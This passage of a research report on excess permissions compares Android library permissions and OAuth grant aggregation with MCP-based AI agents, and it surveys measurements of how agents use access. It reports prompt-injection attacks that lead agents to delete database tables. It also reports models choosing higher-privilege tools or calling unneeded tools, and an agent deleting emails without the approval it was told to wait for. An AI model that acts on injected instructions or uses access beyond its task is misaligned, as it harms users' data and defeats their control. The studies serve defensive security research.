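AdDroid also makes advertising part of Android. The app calls a standard function, and a system service fetches the ad from the ad network. The app requests a new permission to show ads or location-based ads, instead of requesting internet access and location for advertising. The user can then see that the app contains advertising, and the ad company has no code inside the app. But ad companies would be limited to the features the built-in service offered, and the design does not cover libraries for payments, analytics or social networks.

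Running ads in a separate process also can't stop the app from giving them data. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledged that an app with permission to read the user's exact location could pass the coordinates to an ad that lacked that permission. Taylor and colleagues found that ad libraries provided functions for receiving user data from apps, with instructions for developers on using them.

### Checking which code makes a request

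FLEXDROID leaves the library in the app's process. The developer lists the permissions for each library in a few added lines of the manifest. When the app asks for something that requires a permission, such as the camera, FLEXDROID has Android determine which code is behind the request.

1. It pauses the part of the program that made the request.
2. It reads the call stack, the record of which functions have called which others and are waiting for them to finish.
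3. It identifies the modules on the stack, meaning the app's own code and any libraries.
4. It allows the request only if every one of those modules has the permission. Otherwise it refuses or, if the developer prefers, returns fake data.

If modules M₁ to Mₖ are on the stack and P(M) is the set of permissions for module M, the request can use only

P(M₁) ∩ P(M₂) ∩ … ∩ P(Mₖ),

which is the set of permissions that all of them have. A shared policy gives every module the union of all needs, while FLEXDROID gives each request the intersection along its chain of callers.

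Suppose an app may use the camera and the internet, but its ad library may use only the internet. Android denies the library access to the camera if it requests access directly. It also denies access if the library calls the app's own photo function, because the library is still on the call stack. The rule prevents the library from using the app as a confused deputy.

This works only if the call stack is accurate, and a malicious library can falsify it by generating code that carries the app's name or by starting a new thread (a separate sequence of execution) whose stack doesn't show which code started it. FLEXDROID therefore limits new threads and newly loaded code to the permissions of the code that created them. A library can also contain native code, which runs directly on the processor and could overwrite the stack in memory, so FLEXDROID uses a feature of the phone's processor to confine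 native code to a separate region of memory.

Seo and colleagues tested the blocking by withdrawing all permissions from a component in each of eight popular apps. None of the eight components got the resource it requested. The checks slowed six common tasks, such as sending an email or taking a photograph, by 0.51% to 5.22%. Opening a single file took about twice as long, but that added less than a thousandth of a second.

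Compatibility was a bigger problem than speed. Seo and colleagues ran 32 popular apps for ten minutes each, and five crashed, including Facebook and Uber. All five ran normally when the researchers turned off the confinement of native code. The design also did not stop one library's native code from tampering with another library's memory. The intersection rule restricts the app's own code whenever a library calls it. If a tap on an advertisement triggers a function in the app, that function can't open the contact list unless the ad library has permission to do so too.

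### Why developers had little reason to adopt the remedies

These designs would have protected users, but developers and ad companies would have had to adopt them. Taylor and colleagues explain that ad companies use location and similar data to target ads, which earns more money for both them and the developer. A developer who restricted an ad library could lose income. Shekhar and colleagues hoped that protection against fake clicks would win over advertisers and that shorter permission lists would attract users. They also expected some users to use the separation to block all ads.

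Many developers were slow to adopt a permission change that Google had built into Android itself. Android 6.0, released in October 2015, lets users accept or refuse individual permissions while an app is running, but at first this applied only to apps whose developers had opted in by targeting the new version. Taylor and colleagues found that about 60% of popular apps still did not target that version by 2017. Of those apps, 64% had been updated since its release, on average almost a year after it, so their developers were still maintaining them but had not made this change.

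Asking for permissions at run time can reduce how many an app holds, but it doesn't divide them among the app's libraries. A user can refuse to give a weather app the phone's location. If the user agrees, every library in the app gets the location too.

Google later tried to separate the permissions of libraries from those of the apps that include them. Its *SDK Runtime overview* describes an Android 14 feature that runs other companies' libraries, called SDKs (software development kits), in a separate process. By default, that process had a short list of permissions suited to advertising, which let it use the internet and read basic information about the phone and an advertising identifier. It could not read the app's memory or files.

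The separation was incomplete. All the SDKs that an app loaded this way ran in the same process, according to Google's API documentation, *SdkSandboxManager*. An advertising SDK and an analytics SDK therefore still shared one set of permissions, though it was much smaller than the app's. Google's *Backward compatibility for the SDK Runtime* adds that developers could also bundle an SDK with the app, in which case it ran in the app's process as before.

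The feature required SDK makers to remove native code and replace direct function calls with messages between processes. Their SDKs could no longer send notifications. App developers had to handle cases in which the SDK process stopped while the app kept running.

In October 2025, Google announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) that it would retire the SDK Runtime and several other advertising technologies, citing low adoption and feedback about their expected value. According to Google's documentation, "the SDK sandbox is no longer supported." Android's libraries therefore run with their apps' permissions, as they did when Felt and colleagues studied them in 2011, except that users can now refuse individual permissions.

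### How far the comparison with agents goes

The Android studies confirm the union argument's prediction. Bühler and colleagues modeled AgentBound's manifest for MCP servers on Android's app manifest.

The percentages don't carry over to agents, because they describe apps from 2011 to 2017 and depend heavily on the advertising business. Android apps also start with access only to their own files, and developers must request the rest. A local MCP server without a sandbox starts with access to everything in the user's account, so it could easily have more excess access than the one or two unneeded permissions that Felt and colleagues usually found.

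A more basic difference is that an app's developer decides in advance which library functions the app will call, while an agent's model chooses tools and their arguments during the task. Because the app and library code are both fixed, a program like Stowaway can read an Android app and list the permissions it could need, although Stowaway could not trace some of the calls in 105 of 900 apps. In an agent, static analysis can still find what a calendar reader needs, because its code does one job, but it can't do this for a tool that runs arbitrary commands, because the commands aren't in the tool's code.

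The model's role also changes who can exploit excess permissions. On Android, someone usually had to write or insert malicious code before a library would misuse the app's permissions. In an agent, prompt injection can cause harm through tools that contain no malicious code, especially if one of them runs arbitrary commands.

For the same reason, FLEXDROID's method doesn't transfer well to agent runtimes. It works because a library that requests access appears on the call stack. A web page that misleads a model never calls anything, so the stack shows only the runtime calling a tool. A runtime could treat each text the model has read as a caller and grant only the permissions that all the callers share. But the documentation agent from the earlier example would then lose its permission to write the README file as soon as it downloaded a web page, since the page's author isn't permitted to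 write to the user's folder.

Separate processes suit agents better than they suited apps. An advertisement has to share a screen with its app, and many libraries exchange objects in memory with the code around them. Local MCP servers already run as separate processes and exchange messages, so whoever runs the agent can sandbox one without rewriting it. Google, by contrast, needed SDK makers to change their products. The financial obstacle may also be smaller, since a calendar server doesn't normally pay the runtime's developer for access to the user's location. Someone still has to decide what each tool may access, and the slow adoption of Android's run-time permissions suggests that many developers will put this off unless required to do it.

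Running the parts in separate processes doesn't stop data from passing between them, in Android apps or in agents. But an Android app could give the user's location to an advertisement only if the developer had written code to do so, whereas a model routinely passes data between tools.

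## What did OAuth show about services that collect many grants?

An OAuth grant gives a company's servers access to a user's online account even when the user's devices are off, whereas an Android permission gives an app access to one phone. Some services collect grants to many of a user's accounts to move data between them. These services are the closest precedent for an agent that reads from one service and writes to another, and researchers have measured how much unneeded access they hold.

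### How a grant works and why it lasts

Suppose a travel app wants to read a user's email. The grant usually takes six steps.

1. The developer registers the app with the email provider, which issues an identifier and a secret.
2. When a user chooses to connect an email account, the app sends the user's browser to the provider with the identifier and the scopes it wants.
3. The provider asks the user to log in and shows a consent screen describing the request.
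4. If the user accepts, the provider returns the browser to the app with a short code.
5. The app's server sends the code and the secret to the provider and receives an access token.
6. The server includes the token in each later request for email, and the provider checks that the token's scopes cover the request.

The user takes no part after step 4. The app can read one flight confirmation today and the whole mailbox next year under the same grant, because the provider doesn't check what a request is for. Access tokens often expire, but the provider may also issue a refresh token, which the app can exchange for a new access token without asking the user again. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers end an app's access only after the app hasn't used it for six months, and that a few never end it. An app that checks the mailbox every day keeps its access until somebody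 revokes it.

Few apps need access at arbitrary times. Li and colleagues examined 62 apps from Google's Workspace marketplace. Thirty-six needed data only when the user did something, such as saving a diagram, and 19 needed it on a schedule. The other seven needed it once, during setup, so their tokens had no use afterwards. In a larger sample of 218 apps from four marketplaces, only six needed access at times that neither the user nor a schedule determined. One was a service that tests code whenever a colleague submits a change.

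Unused grants accumulate in companies too. *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report*, by the security vendor Material Security, describes thousands of grants, many of them dormant, across 20 organizations' Workspace accounts. Nearly 9,000 of the grants gave full access to Google Drive.

### Two causes of excess

A grant can be too broad because the app requests more than it needs, which the developer can fix by changing the request. It can also be too broad because the provider offers no narrower scope, so even a careful developer has to ask for too much.

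Li and colleagues give an example of the second case. A travel feature in Uber extracts itineraries from flight confirmation emails. Gmail has no scope for flight confirmations, so the feature must request permission to read the whole mailbox. Providers could add narrower scopes, as Google did for its calendar with one that reveals only when a user is free or busy. But providers can't easily anticipate every app's needs, such as an expense app that wants receipts or a trip planner that wants hotel and flight bookings.

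Of the 62 apps, 50 (81%) requested more data than their features required. Two of the researchers inferred each app's needs from its description because they couldn't see its source code. They could have missed a legitimate use that the description left out.

A larger audit in 2026 suggests that developers often request broad scopes even when narrower ones exist. Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish* reports that OhAuth, a research project of the identity security company Offroad, compared the scopes requested by apps in 1,595 Google Workspace listings and 1,295 GitHub listings with each app's stated function. It flagged 677 apps, or 23%, for at least one permission that went beyond that function. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *OAuth app listings*, Offroad used its own software agent to find these cases.

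Philip Shteyn, Offroad's chief technology officer, divided the flagged apps into two groups:

| Marketplace | Right kind of access, but too much | Access apparently unrelated to the app's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | About 90% | About 10% |
| GitHub | About 60% | About 40% |

A typical Google case is an app that saves files from web addresses to Google Drive. It has more than 3.8 million installations and can view, edit and delete every file in a user's Drive. Shteyn said that in many Workspace cases, a narrower scope existed but the app didn't use it. Nudge Security, another vendor, describes one such scope, which limits an app to the files a user opens with it. In a smaller group of cases, no available scope was narrow enough. This group includes apps that edit spreadsheets, because Google has no scope that allows editing a spreadsheet without also allowing deletion.

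These percentages are rough. Help Net Security gives no error rate for the flagging, and an app with an incomplete description could appear to request unrelated access. Offroad also sells protection against the risks it reports. Offroad's overall figure is far below the 81% that Li and colleagues found, probably because the two groups used different samples and standards. Both found that apps usually request the right kind of access but more of it than they need. A reviewer who checks only the kind of access, such as whether an app that requests file access handles files, will miss most of the excess.

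The audit also found grants that had outlasted the companies holding them. The websites of 206 publishers' apps no longer worked, and the domains of 89 apps were for sale. Google and GitHub review apps mainly when they are first listed, so an app can stay in the marketplace and keep its users' grants after its publisher disappears. Someone who buys the abandoned domain could try to recover the publisher's account and take over the app and its access. This is a form of permission creep because the grant stays the same after the reason for trusting its holder is gone.

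Li and colleagues propose a way to narrow access without waiting for providers. Their program, OAuthHub, runs on the user's phone or computer. It obtains the broad grant itself, extracts the dates from the flight emails and sends only those to the travel app. The developer must declare in advance which data the app needs and when. However, the user's device then holds broad tokens for many accounts, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers. The researchers also expect some developers to resist because they make money from the extra data, as Android's advertising companies did.

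### One platform with tokens for many services

Automation platforms let people connect services with simple rules, such as "if I post a picture to Instagram, save it to Dropbox". The platform stores tokens for both services so that it can run the rule while the user is away. One such platform, IFTTT ("If This Then That"), connected to 297 services as of April 2016. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017) studied how much access its tokens gave.

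IFTTT called its connection to a service a channel. Each channel offered triggers, which could start a rule, and actions, which a rule could carry out. The Google Drive channel had four actions: uploading a file, creating a document, adding text to a document and adding a row to a spreadsheet. A user whose only rule uploaded photographs needed just the first. But the user authorized the channel once for all future rules, so the token had to cover all four. It needed the union of the permissions for every possible rule, just as an agent runtime needs the union of the permissions for its tools. Channels offered 3.5 triggers and two actions on average, while a rule used one trigger from one channel and one action from another.

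The token permitted more than the channel's four actions. It could also be used to delete files, which no IFTTT rule could do. *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, a 2018 version of the work, explains that IFTTT had left deletion out of the channel because it was too risky. That protected users from a badly written rule but not from someone who stole the token. Removing a deletion tool from an agent's list has the same limitation if the agent's token still permits deletion.

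Measuring the excess was difficult because IFTTT's code was secret and its servers received the tokens directly from other companies' servers. Fernandes and colleagues obtained some equivalent tokens by registering their own application with a service and requesting the scopes that IFTTT used. They obtained others by exploiting weaknesses in the login process, using only their own test accounts.

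They then called each function that a service documented, once with the valid token and once with a copy they had corrupted. They needed the second call because they filled in the functions' arguments at random, so a call could fail even when the token permitted it. If the valid token returned an error about the arguments and the corrupted one returned an error about permission, the valid token had access. Finally, they checked by hand whether any trigger or action could plausibly use the function. When in doubt, they counted the function as needed, so their result is a lower bound.

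In tests of 941 functions on 24 channels, 18 channels (75%) had access to functions that none of their triggers or actions needed, with an average of 26 such functions each. Across all 24, about two-thirds of the accessible functions were unnecessary. One token could be used to replace the software on an internet-connected circuit board, and another to turn off a home's video surveillance.

The 75% figure comes from 24 of the 297 channels and isn't an estimate for all of them. The researchers could measure only 69 channels this way, and from those they chose eight popular ones and all 16 that controlled physical devices. The 24 accounted for 80% of the rules that involved the 69, though.

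Users could do little to limit the access. Fernandes and colleagues recorded the consent screens of 128 channels, and on 122 of them users could only accept or refuse the whole request. For 107 channels, the request contained no detailed scope, only a general label such as "ifttt" or nothing. The researchers couldn't tell whether IFTTT or the services were responsible, because either could have written a channel, and some services offered no narrower scopes.

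IFTTT stored its users' tokens centrally, which made excess permissions more dangerous. Fernandes and colleagues surveyed seven automation platforms and concluded that a break-in at one could expose the tokens of all its users. IFTTT alone had 11 million users. A remote MCP server that stores tokens for many customers concentrates risk in the same way, whereas a local server usually holds only one person's tokens.

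### A token that works for one rule

Fernandes and colleagues designed a platform that can email a user whenever someone adds an item to a shopping list, without ever receiving a broad token.

1. The user connects the list and email services through an app on a phone. The app receives a transfer token from each service, which it can exchange for narrower tokens, and keeps both on the phone.
2. When the user creates the rule, the app exchanges the transfer tokens for two that work only for this rule. One lets the platform receive notice of new items, and the other lets it call the email service's sending function with the arguments the user chose.
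3. The app gives these two tokens to the platform.
4. When someone adds an item, the list service sends the platform a signed message with the time and the item.
5. The platform forwards the message to the email service with the second token. The email service checks the signature, the time, the function and the arguments before it sends anything.

An attacker who controls the platform can't send an email unless somebody has just added an item, and can't change the item without invalidating the signature. The user sees no more consent screens than before, because the app obtains the narrow tokens itself. The checks added less than 15 milliseconds to the time a rule took to run. But the online services have to change their software to issue and check the new tokens, and an attacker on the platform can still read the data passing through it.

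The design would suit an agent that performs a fixed task, such as mailing a report every Monday. It is harder to use when the model decides what to do as it goes along. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out my travel" hasn't specified which functions it will call or with what arguments, so the service has no rule from which to derive a narrow token.

### Excess in the data that comes back

Even a token limited to the right function can give access to too much data. Chen, Alhanahnah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of excess access in *Practical Data Access Minimization in Trigger-Action Platforms*. Token-level excess is access to functions that a rule doesn't need, and attribute-level excess is access to unneeded fields in the data that a permitted function returns. They also confirmed that automation platforms had not fixed the token-level excess that Fernandes and colleagues had found.

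For example, a rule on the automation service IFTTT might post the sender and subject of any email from a bank to the workplace chat service Slack if the email arrives between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The email service still sends IFTTT the full text of every message from the bank, including those that arrive at night, when the rule does nothing. A narrower OAuth scope wouldn't help if the email service's function for reading new email always returns the full text.

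The researchers' system, minTAP, removes the extra fields before they reach IFTTT. A browser extension reads the rule as the user creates it, works out which fields it uses and signs that list. The email service then checks the signature and blanks out the fields the rule doesn't use. IFTTT doesn't have to cooperate, but the email service has to install the added code. If a rule has a condition, such as the office hours in the example, the email service can check the condition itself and send nothing when the rule would not act.

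In a study of 34,419 public IFTTT rules that used private data, the median rule received four fields it didn't need. The researchers estimated from the fields' names that 79% of the rules received but didn't use at least one highly sensitive field, such as a location or a link to a private file.

Agents have the same problem with tool results. A calendar tool might return every event's description when the model needs only the times, and the model could then pass the private data in those descriptions to another tool. minTAP can identify unneeded fields because an IFTTT rule lists the fields it uses, whereas a model often has to read the data to find out what is relevant. A tool's developer can still reduce the excess with a separate function that returns only free and busy times.

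### New failures from linking many accounts

Collecting accounts in one place also creates weaknesses unrelated to overly broad scopes. A platform goes through the OAuth steps separately for each service a user links. Unlike an app that connects to a single service, it can confuse two of these processes, and may then give one app the code meant for another.

*Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 integration platforms, including automation services, voice assistants and smart-home systems. Eleven were vulnerable to an attack in which a malicious app on the platform takes over a user's account with another app. Another five were vulnerable to a related attack that can link an account without the user intending it. The 16 vulnerable platforms included products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In some cases the victim only had to click a link. The researchers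 reported the flaws and worked with the companies on fixes.

Narrower scopes would have limited what an attacker could do with a stolen account, but they wouldn't have prevented the theft. The attacks depended on the platforms' open marketplaces, where anyone can publish an app. MCP is similarly open, since anyone can write a server and a user can connect an agent to it.

Linked apps can also misuse one another's access. In *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied Slack and Microsoft Teams apps that let workers control other services by typing messages. Some apps have permission to send messages as the user, and Teams didn't show the receiving app whether a person or another app had written a message. As a result, 427 Teams apps, or 33% of those in the official directory, would act on a message from another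 app. A malicious app with permission only to send messages could make one of these apps, which connects to the code storage site Bitbucket, accept a change to the user's code. The Bitbucket app would then be a confused deputy, much like an agent that follows instructions in an email.

### How MCP handles scopes now

MCP's authorization rules use OAuth, but they are optional and cover only servers that the runtime reaches over HTTP. A server that runs as a subprocess gets its credentials from its local environment instead. Those credentials may include a database password, which OAuth scopes can't restrict.

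Model Context Protocol (2025) lists requests for additional scopes among the major changes in its November 25, 2025 revision. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the current procedure, which consists mostly of recommendations. When a server refuses a call for lack of access, it should name all the scopes the call requires, so that the user doesn't face a separate consent screen for each. These scopes can depend on the call's arguments as well as on the tool. As in Soormally's proposal, the runtime adds the newly required scopes to those it has already requested. The user then approves the larger set, and the runtime retries the call with the new token.

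This improves on IFTTT's arrangement, in which the first grant covered everything a future rule might do. Developers can divide access finely. Soormally writes that WunderGraph's server has separate scopes for connecting, listing tools and calling them, in addition to the scopes that individual tools require.

The Model Context Protocol has no step that removes a scope after the call that needed it. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool for deleting a company's main database. The request goes ahead because the user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, and the server has no standard way to check whether the user is still present. The protocol recommends that servers accept tokens with reduced scopes, so a runtime could ask for a narrower token, but no rule calls for this. The runtime may also request refresh tokens, which can keep the larger set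 of scopes in use long after the task ends.

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes that an agent reduce its access as it works. The paper is a draft by two Huawei engineers, not an adopted standard. The agent plans its steps, adds up the scopes they require and asks the user to approve them all at once. After each step, it exchanges its token for one without the scopes it no longer needs, and it revokes the last token at the end. Jia and Peng call the access that would otherwise remain "residual privilege". They acknowledge that users may approve a long list without understanding it, a problem that also affects repeated prompts.

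The difference is easy to calculate for a task of ten steps, each needing one scope that no other step needs. One measure of the agent's total access is the number of scopes it holds at each step, added up over all ten steps, which is at least 10.

| Method | Consent screens | Scopes held, added over the ten steps | Scopes left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request everything first and keep it | 1 | 100 | 10 |
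| Add scopes when needed (MCP) | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| Request everything first, then drop scopes after use (Jia and Peng) | 1 | 55 | 0 |
| Add scopes when needed and drop them after use | 10 | 10 | 0 |

MCP's method and Jia and Peng's give the agent the same total access during the task, but the agent has the most access at the end under MCP's method and at the start under Jia and Peng's. The last method is the closest to least privilege, but the user may have to approve a scope again if the agent has dropped it and a later step needs it. Jia and Peng's method also requires an accurate plan, which an agent may not have if each step depends on the result of the one before.

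All these methods depend on servers that define narrow scopes and runtimes that can request them. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, gurudatta-stripe (February 2026) reported that the code editor Cursor had no way to approve additional scopes during a session, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. Someone who replied had trouble finding a server to test the feature on. All the MCP servers they used granted the full permissions of the user's account.

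## How much excess access do today's agents have, and do they use it?

Let G be the access an agent or tool holds, N the access its job needs, and U the access it uses. The excess granted is G \ N, the access it holds but doesn't need. The excess exercised is U \ N, the access it uses but doesn't need. An agent can't use access it doesn't have, so the excess exercised is always part of the excess granted and may be empty. For example, a calendar reader that can delete files has excess access even if it never deletes one.

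Researchers estimate how much excess access agents have by reading the code and setup instructions of MCP servers. They estimate how much of it agents use by giving them tasks and recording which tools they call.

### Access granted to database servers

The most direct measurement of granted access covers MCP servers that connect agents to databases. These servers log in with a stored credential and turn tool calls into SQL, the standard database query language. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) searched 10,862 server records from two public collections, identified 272 servers for SQL databases and obtained the code for 254 of them.

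The researchers sorted database privileges into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administration, which includes deleting whole tables and managing accounts. For each server, they compared the level the developers requested in setup instructions and connection settings with the highest level the queries in the code needed. In 207 of the 254 repositories (81.5%), the developers had requested a higher level than the code needed. In 47, the developers explicitly requested full control of the database, though 31 of those 47 servers only read data and added rows. One developer recommended a superuser account for a server that read three tables of metadata.

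Because the method uses only three levels, it misses some excess, such as when a server needs one table but can read all of them. It can also overstate the excess, because it leaves out queries that don't appear in the code. Errico and colleagues describe the official server for Snowflake, a data warehouse, which has a tool that runs any SQL query the model writes. The privileges that users of such a tool need can't be determined from its code. The 81.5% also describes what developers recommend. An administrator can supply a narrower account, and nobody has measured the rate among servers in use.

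Ma and colleagues demonstrated the danger of excess access by giving an administrator's credential to a server meant only to read data for reports. When they put malicious text in the agent's input, the server sent a command to delete a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database accepted it because the credential was valid.

Sharing a database account can also bundle servers together. A reporting server and a maintenance server that log in with the same account both have all of its privileges, even if they run in separate sandboxes. Ma and colleagues consider it a strong defense to give each server its own account with minimal privileges, but this requires the people who run the servers to coordinate with those who run the database.

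### Capabilities, tool lists and callers

Other research covers a wider range of servers but measures excess access less directly. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that checks a server before deployment. It searches the server's code and tool descriptions for signs of risky capabilities, such as a function that runs system commands. It can also run the server in a sandbox, send it hostile inputs and record which files, programs and network connections the server opens.

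On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search flagged both Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it can't analyze. The sandbox runs flagged all nine. The gap matters because about 61% of the 6,137 servers that Huang, Dai and colleagues collected use JavaScript or the related language TypeScript.

Despite the paper's title, the program reports what a server can do without comparing it with what the server needs to do. One of the paper's examples is a server for reading financial reports, which the program flags as high risk because the server can read files, even though that is its job. The program therefore helps an administrator find G but not N, and the results don't include a rate of over-privilege.

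A server's tool list can reveal excess access without any code analysis. In late 2025, GitHub's official MCP server offered more than 90 tools, according to Errico and colleagues. Some only read pull requests, while others deleted files or the logs of automated jobs. Most runtimes gave users no easy way to enable only a safe subset, so someone who wanted pull request summaries usually got the deletion tools too.

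The list can also grow after the user has approved the server:

1. The user connects an agent to a remote server and approves the connection.
2. The server's operator later adds a tool, for example one that deletes repositories.
3. The runtime retrieves the new list and passes it to the model.
4. The model can now call the new tool, although the user never approved it.

Errico and colleagues report that almost all runtimes add new tools in this way. They recommend that the runtime block any tool that isn't on an approved list and ask the user or an administrator to review it. A new tool works only if the server's credential already permits its operation. An over-broad credential makes updates riskier because a new tool can let the model use a permission that no earlier tool used.

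A server also gives excess access when it reuses one authorization for every call, no matter who makes it. Huang, Dai and colleagues checked their 6,137 servers for this problem and classified 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure. Some Slack servers, for example, log in once with a powerful token and use it for every later call.

The 46.4% includes several faults. In the researchers' breakdown by type of server, only 3% to 10% of each type checked authorization once and stored the result for all later calls. Between 9% and 29% had no check, and 26% to 44% had checks that relied on shared state or did not cover every tool. These figures are rough because the groups overlap and the breakdown covers only about 5,400 servers.

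The headline figure also overstates the danger for many local servers. An attacker can exploit a missing check only by sending calls to the server. A runtime normally has a private channel to a server it launches as a subprocess, so a missing check in such a server is often harmless. The same server becomes dangerous if someone makes it available over a network.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

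An agent with excess access might never use it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, 2026) tested whether agents do by offering them several tools that could do the same job. For a question about a user's schedule, for instance, an agent might have one tool that reads the calendar and another that searches the whole workspace, including email and files.

The researchers rated 3,600 existing tools on a five-level scale, from reading public information to destructive or security-critical actions. They used the ratings to find fields where powerful tools were common, such as databases and finance. They then generated new tools for the test, so that models would be less likely to have seen them in training.

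Each scenario had one request and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. The higher-privilege tools differed from the others in one of five ways: they used administrator authority, affected more people or systems, made lasting changes, skipped a safety check, or exposed more data. Two AI models and two human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task, which left 544 scenarios.

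An agent had up to five turns. The researchers made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. They counted a choice as unnecessary if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it tried all three lower-privilege ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Some totals below are calculated from the paper's results for each type of risk.

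| Model | Scenarios with an unnecessary high-privilege call |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% |
| GLM-5 | 9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3% |

The two worst models are small models that people can run on their own computers. Rates vary too much between models for one number to describe agents in general, and AI companies have released stronger models since the test.

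The more careful models made most of their unnecessary calls after a failure. GPT-5.2 overreached in 53 scenarios. In five of them it chose a high-privilege tool immediately, in 13 it did so after one lower-privilege tool had failed, and in 35 it did so after two had failed. Yang and colleagues suggest that failures make models lose confidence in lower-privilege tools. A lost connection is no reason to expect administrator access to work better, but trying something different after two failures is a common way to solve problems. Under a less strict definition, some of these 35 cases would not count as overreach.

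Models chose tools that relaxed a restriction more often than tools that affected more people. Qwen3.5-397B used a tool that skipped a safety check in 46% of the scenarios where such a tool was available, but chose a tool with a wider reach in only 13% of the scenarios that tested for that.

### What prompting and training changed

General safety training did not reliably stop models from using more access than harmless tasks required. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but the rate of unnecessary high-privilege use fell only from 69% to 63% in one model and rose from 50% to 61% in the other.

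The researchers also added a security principle to the prompt, telling agents to prefer the least powerful tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before escalating. This lowered the rate, but by less once the lower-privilege tools began to fail.

Training models to prefer lower-privilege tools worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then had them practice on simulated tasks. The training rewarded success with lower-privilege tools and penalized early escalation, most heavily when the model hadn't tried a lower-privilege tool at all. After training, Qwen3-8B overreached in 27% of scenarios, down from 65%, and its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool use barely changed. The test scenarios were new to the model but followed the same design as the training scenarios, so the improvement may be smaller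 with real tools.

An instruction in a prompt also has no effect once it is lost from the model's input. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to wait for approval before acting. The agent began deleting emails, apparently because the instruction was lost when it condensed a large inbox to fit the model's input. Permission to read mail but not delete it would have prevented the deletions even after the instruction was lost.

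### Calls that the user did not request

An agent can also exceed its task by calling too many tools, even if none of them is especially powerful. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a banking agent to check a balance. One call is enough, but the agent may also retrieve transactions, savings and card details.

Their test covered eight areas that involve private data, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. Two annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the literal words of each request. The main measure is

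scope inflation = number of tools called ÷ number of tools needed.

All seven models averaged more than 1, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. This came to about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the necessary tools than any other model, so its lowest score doesn't show good judgment.

The wording of the request had the largest effect. Each request had precise, moderate and vague versions that needed the same tools. Models called almost exactly the right number of tools for the precise versions but about 2.7 times as many as necessary for the vague ones.

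Zhang, Wan and colleagues explain this as a balance between two errors. Suppose that leaving out a necessary tool costs r times as much as calling an unnecessary one. An agent that wants to minimize the expected cost should call any tool whose probability of being needed is above

1 ÷ (1 + r).

If r is 9, the threshold is 10%. An agent that gives each of five extra tools a 20% chance of being useful will call all five, although on average only one is needed. A vague request makes more tools seem possibly relevant, so more of them pass the threshold. The researchers offer this as a way to interpret the results and don't claim that models perform the calculation.

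The model also predicts that each added tool will increase the excess by less than the one before, since later additions tend to be less relevant. In the test, scope inflation rose to 1.97 as the number of available tools grew from 4 to 24, then leveled off, reaching 2.00 at 36 tools.

In one experiment, the researchers gave agents a list of permitted tools in the prompt. When the list contained exactly the tools needed, unnecessary calls almost disappeared and the agents still made about 95% of the necessary ones. When the list included extra tools, unnecessary calls increased roughly in proportion. This suggests that agents will use some of the extra tools that a shared policy permits, even without an attacker.

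Asking models to justify each planned call made the problem slightly worse, because they treated a stated reason as permission. Asking them to remove calls that the request didn't require worked better. Combining the two steps lowered scope inflation from 2.28 to 1.68 on moderate and vague requests, but it also reduced the share of necessary tools that the models called from 94% to 89%.

Human judges reviewed 340 of the extra calls and considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. For precise requests, 93% were unwanted. The literal standard therefore works well for precise requests, but it classes some useful calls as excess when a request is vague.

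### Using access under attack

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents use their access when an attacker interferes. Their test system, GrantBox, runs 10 real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud computers, databases, email, files and other resources. It gives agents ordinary requests that need 5.67 tools on average, and inserts malicious instructions into the material the agents read.

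The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3. On average, 84.8% of the attacks succeeded: 90.55% when the agents decided on each step as they went, and 79.05% when they made a complete plan first. Planning helped three of the models, probably because they could compare an injected instruction with the plan. DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse with a plan.

These agents had no defenses beyond the models' own training, and the attackers gave plausible reasons for their instructions. By contrast, in the July 2026 test that Willison described, none of 720 attacks succeeded against newer models with automated checks. The two tests also used different attacks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the newer models and the checks each contributed to the improvement.

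GrantBox also doesn't separate excess access from necessary access. An attack that deletes a database may use a tool that the user's request required. The results show that misled agents will use dangerous permissions, but not how many attacks would have failed under least privilege.

### The lack of a common measure

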